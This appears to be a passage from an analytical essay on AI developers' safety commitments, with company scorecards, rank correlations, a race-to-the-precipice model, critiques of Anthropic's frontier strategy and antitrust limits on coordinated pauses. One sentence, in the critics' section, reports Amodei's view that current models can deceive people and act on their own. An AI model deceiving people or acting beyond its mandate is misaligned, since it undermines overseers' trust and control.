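| Other signatories | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Inflection 37%, Stability AI 37%, Apple 13% | 41% |

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%, partly because those without models that generate sound or images passed automatically. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the item-by-item scores average 23% and ten companies scored zero. Some may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

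The scores therefore measure what companies disclose more than what they do. OpenAI came first on evidence running to the end of 2024, the year it disbanded the safety team to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power. That promise was not among the eight commitments, so a company can evidently earn most of the points while breaking a promise much more expensive than the ones being scored. OpenAI did lose the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, as did every company except Google and Inflection.

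Comparing ranks is a rough test of whether bigger companies did better. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists 2024 market values for seven of the 16 companies. A company with a high market value can usually raise money easily, though market value doesn't measure spare cash. Companies with equal scores each get the average of their ranks.

| Company | Market value, billions of dollars | Size rank | Score | Score rank | Difference in rank, squared |
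|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 3,142 | 1 | 73% | 2 | 1 |
| Apple | 2,638 | 2 | 13% | 7 | 25 |
| Nvidia | 2,375 | 3 | 50% | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| Amazon | 1,867 | 4 | 67% | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 1,866 | 5 | 77% | 1 | 16 |
| Meta | 1,282 | 6 | 67% | 3.5 | 6.25 |
| Salesforce | 297 | 7 | 50% | 5.5 | 2.25 |
| Total | | | | | 57 |

The standard formula for a rank correlation, with *n* companies and *D* as the total of the last column, is:

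> 1 − 6*D* ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 57) ÷ (7 × 48) = −0.02

A result of +1 would mean that the larger company always scored higher, and −1 that it always scored lower. Here there is essentially no relationship, though the ties make the formula slightly inexact. With so few companies, small changes to the data can shift the result noticeably. It rises to +0.29 without Apple, which signed only five months before the scoring ended. It falls to −0.27 with market values from the end of 2024, when Cyprus Mail (2025) ranked Apple first and Nvidia second.

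In a cruder comparison of all 16 companies, the six worth more than $1 trillion averaged 58% and the other ten averaged 51%. Forum members outscored the rest by about 34 points. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because membership itself helped companies earn the point for sharing information about risks. The commitments also suited companies that build frontier models better than those that mainly use them. Even so, frontier developers scored high far more reliably than very large companies did.

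### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer companies but relies more on judgement. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. For the summer edition, published in July, it gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies across 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, including current harms, governance and plans for keeping very powerful AI under control. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

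| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade |
|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Among the five American companies, size and score run in roughly opposite directions. Alphabet is the largest, followed by SpaceX, which now owns xAI and listed in June at $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Meta comes third on its 2024 value, then Anthropic, which had overtaken OpenAI by the time of The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. In that order, the companies' score ranks are 3, 5, 4, 1 and 2. The squared differences are 4, 9, 1, 9 and 9, which add up to 32:

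> 1 − (6 × 32) ÷ (5 × 24) = −0.6

If Meta was worth more than SpaceX by mid-2026, the figure is −0.5. Adding the four smaller companies, with Alibaba sixth and the other three tied for last, raises it to about +0.5. Very small developers may be unable to pay for much safety work, but extra size doesn't seem to help the largest ones. The four smaller companies are all Chinese or European, so local rules and disclosure habits could explain the difference as much as money does.

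The grades are open to dispute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute can't verify what companies report about themselves, and that several of the graders are known for their worries about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to add.

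According to the evidence behind the grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger levels. Fear of losing ground to rivals can explain why Alphabet and Meta did the same as Anthropic, but a shortage of money can't, because both are among the richest companies in the world.

The same four companies had also once banned military uses and later sought defence work, so the two limits Anthropic defended in February 2026 were what remained of a broader ban. Precise limits like these are easier to keep partly because they rule out less. Reporters asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's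 limits because a human had made the final decision.

### How much can 14 decisions establish?

A few cases are enough to refute a strict rule, such as the claim that a costly refusal requires dominance. But 14 decisions are too few to estimate the separate effects of cash, wording and competition on whether a commitment held, especially since Anthropic and OpenAI made half of them. The three face recognition promises came within four days of one another, under the same public pressure, so they are closer to one case than three.

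The commitments' different ages also distort the comparison. Anthropic's rule on Chinese-owned customers was 15 months old in December 2026, and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms was only nine months old. Google's weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months, and Axon waited more than six years before it began its trial, so both would have counted as kept after 15 months.

The promises also differed in difficulty, and a company can build an excellent record by promising only what it expects to find easy. No American police department is known to have made Microsoft an offer large enough to tempt it, whereas Anthropic's promise to pause could have stopped its main business.

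Many decisions never become public. Google's withdrawal from the drone contest is known only because Bloomberg saw internal records, and other companies may have refused work just as quietly. Others will have accepted contracts despite private misgivings. If that is common, companies with a public record of refusals may be less principled than they look.

Finally, good conduct may lead to success. Anthropic's reputation for caution probably helped it hire researchers and win customers, so some of the money it had in 2026 may have come from earlier restraint. Waddock and Graves found links in both directions between good conduct and financial success among ordinary companies. A high safety score at a rich AI developer doesn't show whether its wealth led to its good conduct or resulted from it.

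## What this means for safety strategies that depend on staying at the frontier

A developer that stays at the frontier for the sake of safety is betting that being there lets it do good it couldn't do from further back. Anthropic has made the fullest public case for that bet. Refusals are only one part of that case, which doesn't require market dominance.

### The case for staying at the frontier

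The oldest argument for staying at the frontier is that a company needs access to frontier models for safety research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the most serious dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, so researchers can't make much progress on them with weaker ones. Some safety methods also work only on large models, and proving that large models are dangerous will probably require large models too. Frontier models cost a great deal to train, and for research purposes, sales matter only as a way to pay for them.

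A leading company may also influence its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top" and gives an example from hiring. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but also, to some extent, for others.

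A leading developer can also give up some of its advantage. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Anthropic's prospectus makes the strategy of staying at the frontier look riskier. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up AI research. Amodei (2026) had warned a month earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this process "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Anthropic's plan therefore relies on an activity that its chief executive wants to slow down.

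### Where the argument can break

Refusals justify staying at the frontier only if being there gives a developer slack, the slack leads it to refuse, and its refusals change outcomes. If each step had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance that all three held would be about one in three. The research argument for staying at the frontier doesn't depend on any of these steps, since a developer that never refused anyone could still do useful safety research.

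Being at the frontier gives a developer little financial slack if its spending commitments grow by as much as its revenue. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and has committed 90% of it, leaving $2 billion to spare. If it doubles its revenue and commits 95%, it still has $2 billion to spare, but a 10% fall in sales would now leave it $2 billion short, where before it would have just broken even. Anthropic has far more cash than this hypothetical company, but in the first half of 2026 it spent about 60% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, and it has promised to spend much more.

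Spare cash doesn't reliably lead to ethical refusals either. Companies with ample cash kept their commitments about as often as companies without it, except for a few promises that cost almost nothing. A boom in a company's main business also makes restraint more expensive, as it did in American metal mines.

Even a refusal that a company can easily afford may change little, because the customer can go to a rival, as the Pentagon did. A refusal still has some effect if the replacement is late or works less well, but several frontier developers have similar capabilities, so a refused customer has good alternatives. Market power helps most with this problem. Axon's refusal kept face recognition off most American body cameras because police had few other suppliers.

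A refusal might still influence other companies by example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed Anthropic in adopting safety policies, though both later added exceptions. More recently, in September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. By the end of the month, six AI companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic can claim only some of the credit, because a serious security incident at OpenAI that July had already alarmed the industry.

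### How a lead affects safety in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of competition, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

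Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to take the extra risk as long as:

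> *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of up to Δ ÷ *e*. Above that level, the second team would gain by taking more risk and overtaking the leader.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 100% | 0% |

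A developer with a big enough lead can take every safety precaution without losing the race, which is the best theoretical support for the frontier strategy. But halving the enmity between the teams improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

Extra rivals usually raise the chance of disaster. The next table gives that chance when *e* is 0.8 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1.

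| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 38% | 59% |
| 5 | 75% | 79% |

With more teams, the top two are likely to be closer together. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. Adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

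The right-hand column is worse than the left because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to take more risk. This is a reason against asking developers to publish more about their progress. But developers need information about each other to check that everyone is keeping an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

The model also suggests that a careful company can do harm by coming second. Suppose *e* is 0.8, the leader's capability is 0.8, and the next team's is 0.4. The leader can then maintain a safety level of 50%. If a new developer enters at 0.7, that level falls to 12.5%, however good the newcomer's intentions are. The newcomer can prevent this only by convincing the leader that it won't take risks to overtake. A believable promise of restraint from the runner-up therefore helps the leader as much as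 a longer lead would.

In the model, teams compete in a single race with one winner and get their leads by luck. Real developers have to spend money to get ahead, and their rivals respond by spending more. If the gap between them stays the same, the extra spending makes the race faster but no safer.

More recent economic models also include the growth that AI would bring, and compare racing developers with a single benevolent planner. The planner would weigh faster growth against the risk of catastrophe and wouldn't care which developer came first. Racing developers gain more from coming first than second, so they have a reason to take risks that bring society no benefit.

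### The critics' case

Anthropic has always acknowledged that it might speed up the race. *Core views on AI safety* says that the company generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, and that it released Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models it described as advancing the frontier, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and the post says the company never clearly acknowledged the change. That impression is hard to prove, but Anthropic did go from holding back its models to releasing leading ones. Amodei now agrees that being ahead speeds up the field.

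In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objects that the essay barely discusses incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster, so a company that says it will resist those incentives needs to explain how.

Critics can also point out that Anthropic's leaders have argued against pausing both when models were weak and when they were strong, for different reasons. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone (Fortune, 2026).

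Amodei replies that the models have changed and that now is the time to slow down. Current models can deceive people and act on their own, so he thinks researchers would learn far more from an extra year today than they would have in 2023. If he is right, a developer could speed up the field early and still do good by slowing it later. Nobody has measured how much a developer speeds up the field or how long a pause it could secure, but suppose its presence brings powerful AI forward by three months and it later persuades everyone to pause for six weeks. The net effect would be good if each week of the pause were more than about twice as useful as each week lost earlier.

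But that reply weakens Anthropic's original research argument. Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If so, safety researchers have plenty to study without the next model. He could answer that the next model will have new problems and that a rival will build it anyway.

Other critics think Anthropic's restraint is far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, attacks the company's plan to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once it starts improving itself, in which case the waits would add only 84 days in total. Amodei has said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

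Investors didn't seem worried by the wait or the six-week training delay Amodei announced with it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have approved, or they may have agreed with Häggström that so little restraint would hardly slow the company down.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the company that is winning the race should help decide its speed. A slowdown that binds everyone helps the leader stay ahead. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without losing commercial advantage. This conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea, and a wish to protect Anthropic's lead can't explain all the support for having that option. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies,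 including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a July statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary.

### Acting together, and the antitrust problem

If several developers hold back at once, none of them has to be dominant, because no rival gets ahead. But each one gains by carrying on while the others stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused.

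An agreement would therefore need a clear trigger, a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* why those features create a legal problem. US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they ordinarily find a deal to limit output illegal without considering its purpose, and a joint pause looks like such a deal.

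The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer would pause if its model failed a test for dangerous abilities, and others would then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but companies also have little reason to trust each other. A formal contract to pause is the most binding version and the most exposed to a lawsuit. A middle option is for each company to sign separately with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

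A good motive may not protect a company from antitrust liability. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competing on price would endanger public safety. Felstead thinks judges might treat the risk of an AI catastrophe differently, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and triple damages.

Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. By Felstead's reasoning, the case should depend on whether the companies agreed on anything or only made similar public statements. But the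 threat of such a suit could make executives more cautious about discussing a slowdown.

Developers can also cooperate without agreeing to a pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, reports on dangerous incidents and shared computing for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tried testing each other's models in 2025. These measures spread the cost of safety, but they don't stop a refused customer from going to another developer. Developers would have to agree to refuse the same customer, which would raise antitrust questions of its own.

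In its charter, OpenAI makes a more drastic promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. In the race model, this would remove a rival and probably lengthen the leader's lead. But OpenAI would decide whether a competitor qualified, and it's hard to imagine its leaders saying that Anthropic did.

### A law for every supplier

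A law that bound every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage of restraint. It would also largely solve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the law aren't conspiring. Even the consumers suing over the alleged slowdown say they don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

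Amodei wants rules like those for aircraft that would require developers to put frontier models through technical testing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also require them to publish regular risk reports and have independent evaluators review them. For such rules to work, a regulator would need enough expertise to judge the tests and enough power to stop a release, since publishing reports doesn't by itself slow developers down.

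American law can't bind Chinese developers, which is the usual objection to slowing down in one country. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic rules would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. This argument is stronger the more those companies rely on copying American models rather than making advances themselves.

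For military uses, Congress would have to restrain the government as well as its suppliers. June's presidential memo moved the rules in the other direction by limiting suppliers' control over models that troops depend on. A law binding every supplier could forbid the limits a developer wants to keep on surveillance or weapons.

### Courts, customers and contracts

Courts make refusals cheaper by limiting retaliation. In the invented example, a customer's retaliation might cost the developer $3 billion, and the developer can absorb only $2 billion. A court that could reliably prevent two-thirds of the damage would reduce the worst-case loss to $1 billion. Courts can do this only if they act before customers leave and if the law doesn't give the government broad discretion, which is partly why Anthropic won one of its cases against the Pentagon and lost the other. Courts also can't order nervous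 contractors to keep buying from the developer.

A developer with many customers has less to fear from any one of them, provided they are independent of each other. A hundred defence contractors could all leave together because they all depend on the Pentagon. The developer also needs more than one supplier of computing capacity and more than one source of investment. A spread of ordinary business customers protects it better than dominance in one market, where the largest buyer may also be the regulator. But if those customers can all leave without notice, they protect it only while its products remain competitive.

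Contracts and charters also help, by making a refusal harder to reverse. Limits in a sales contract let a developer refuse one use without losing the customer, if the customer agrees to them. The developer must then be able to find out how the customer is using the model and stop forbidden uses, neither of which Anthropic could do with the Pentagon.

A promise in a company's charter needs precise wording and someone outside management who can enforce it. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors could cite that purpose to justify accepting or rejecting a contested contract. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had more specific rights, but no right to sue on the company's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit probably kept its legal control partly because state attorneys general could challenge changes. An enforceable charter makes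 it harder to raise money, because investors can see in advance what the company might give up.
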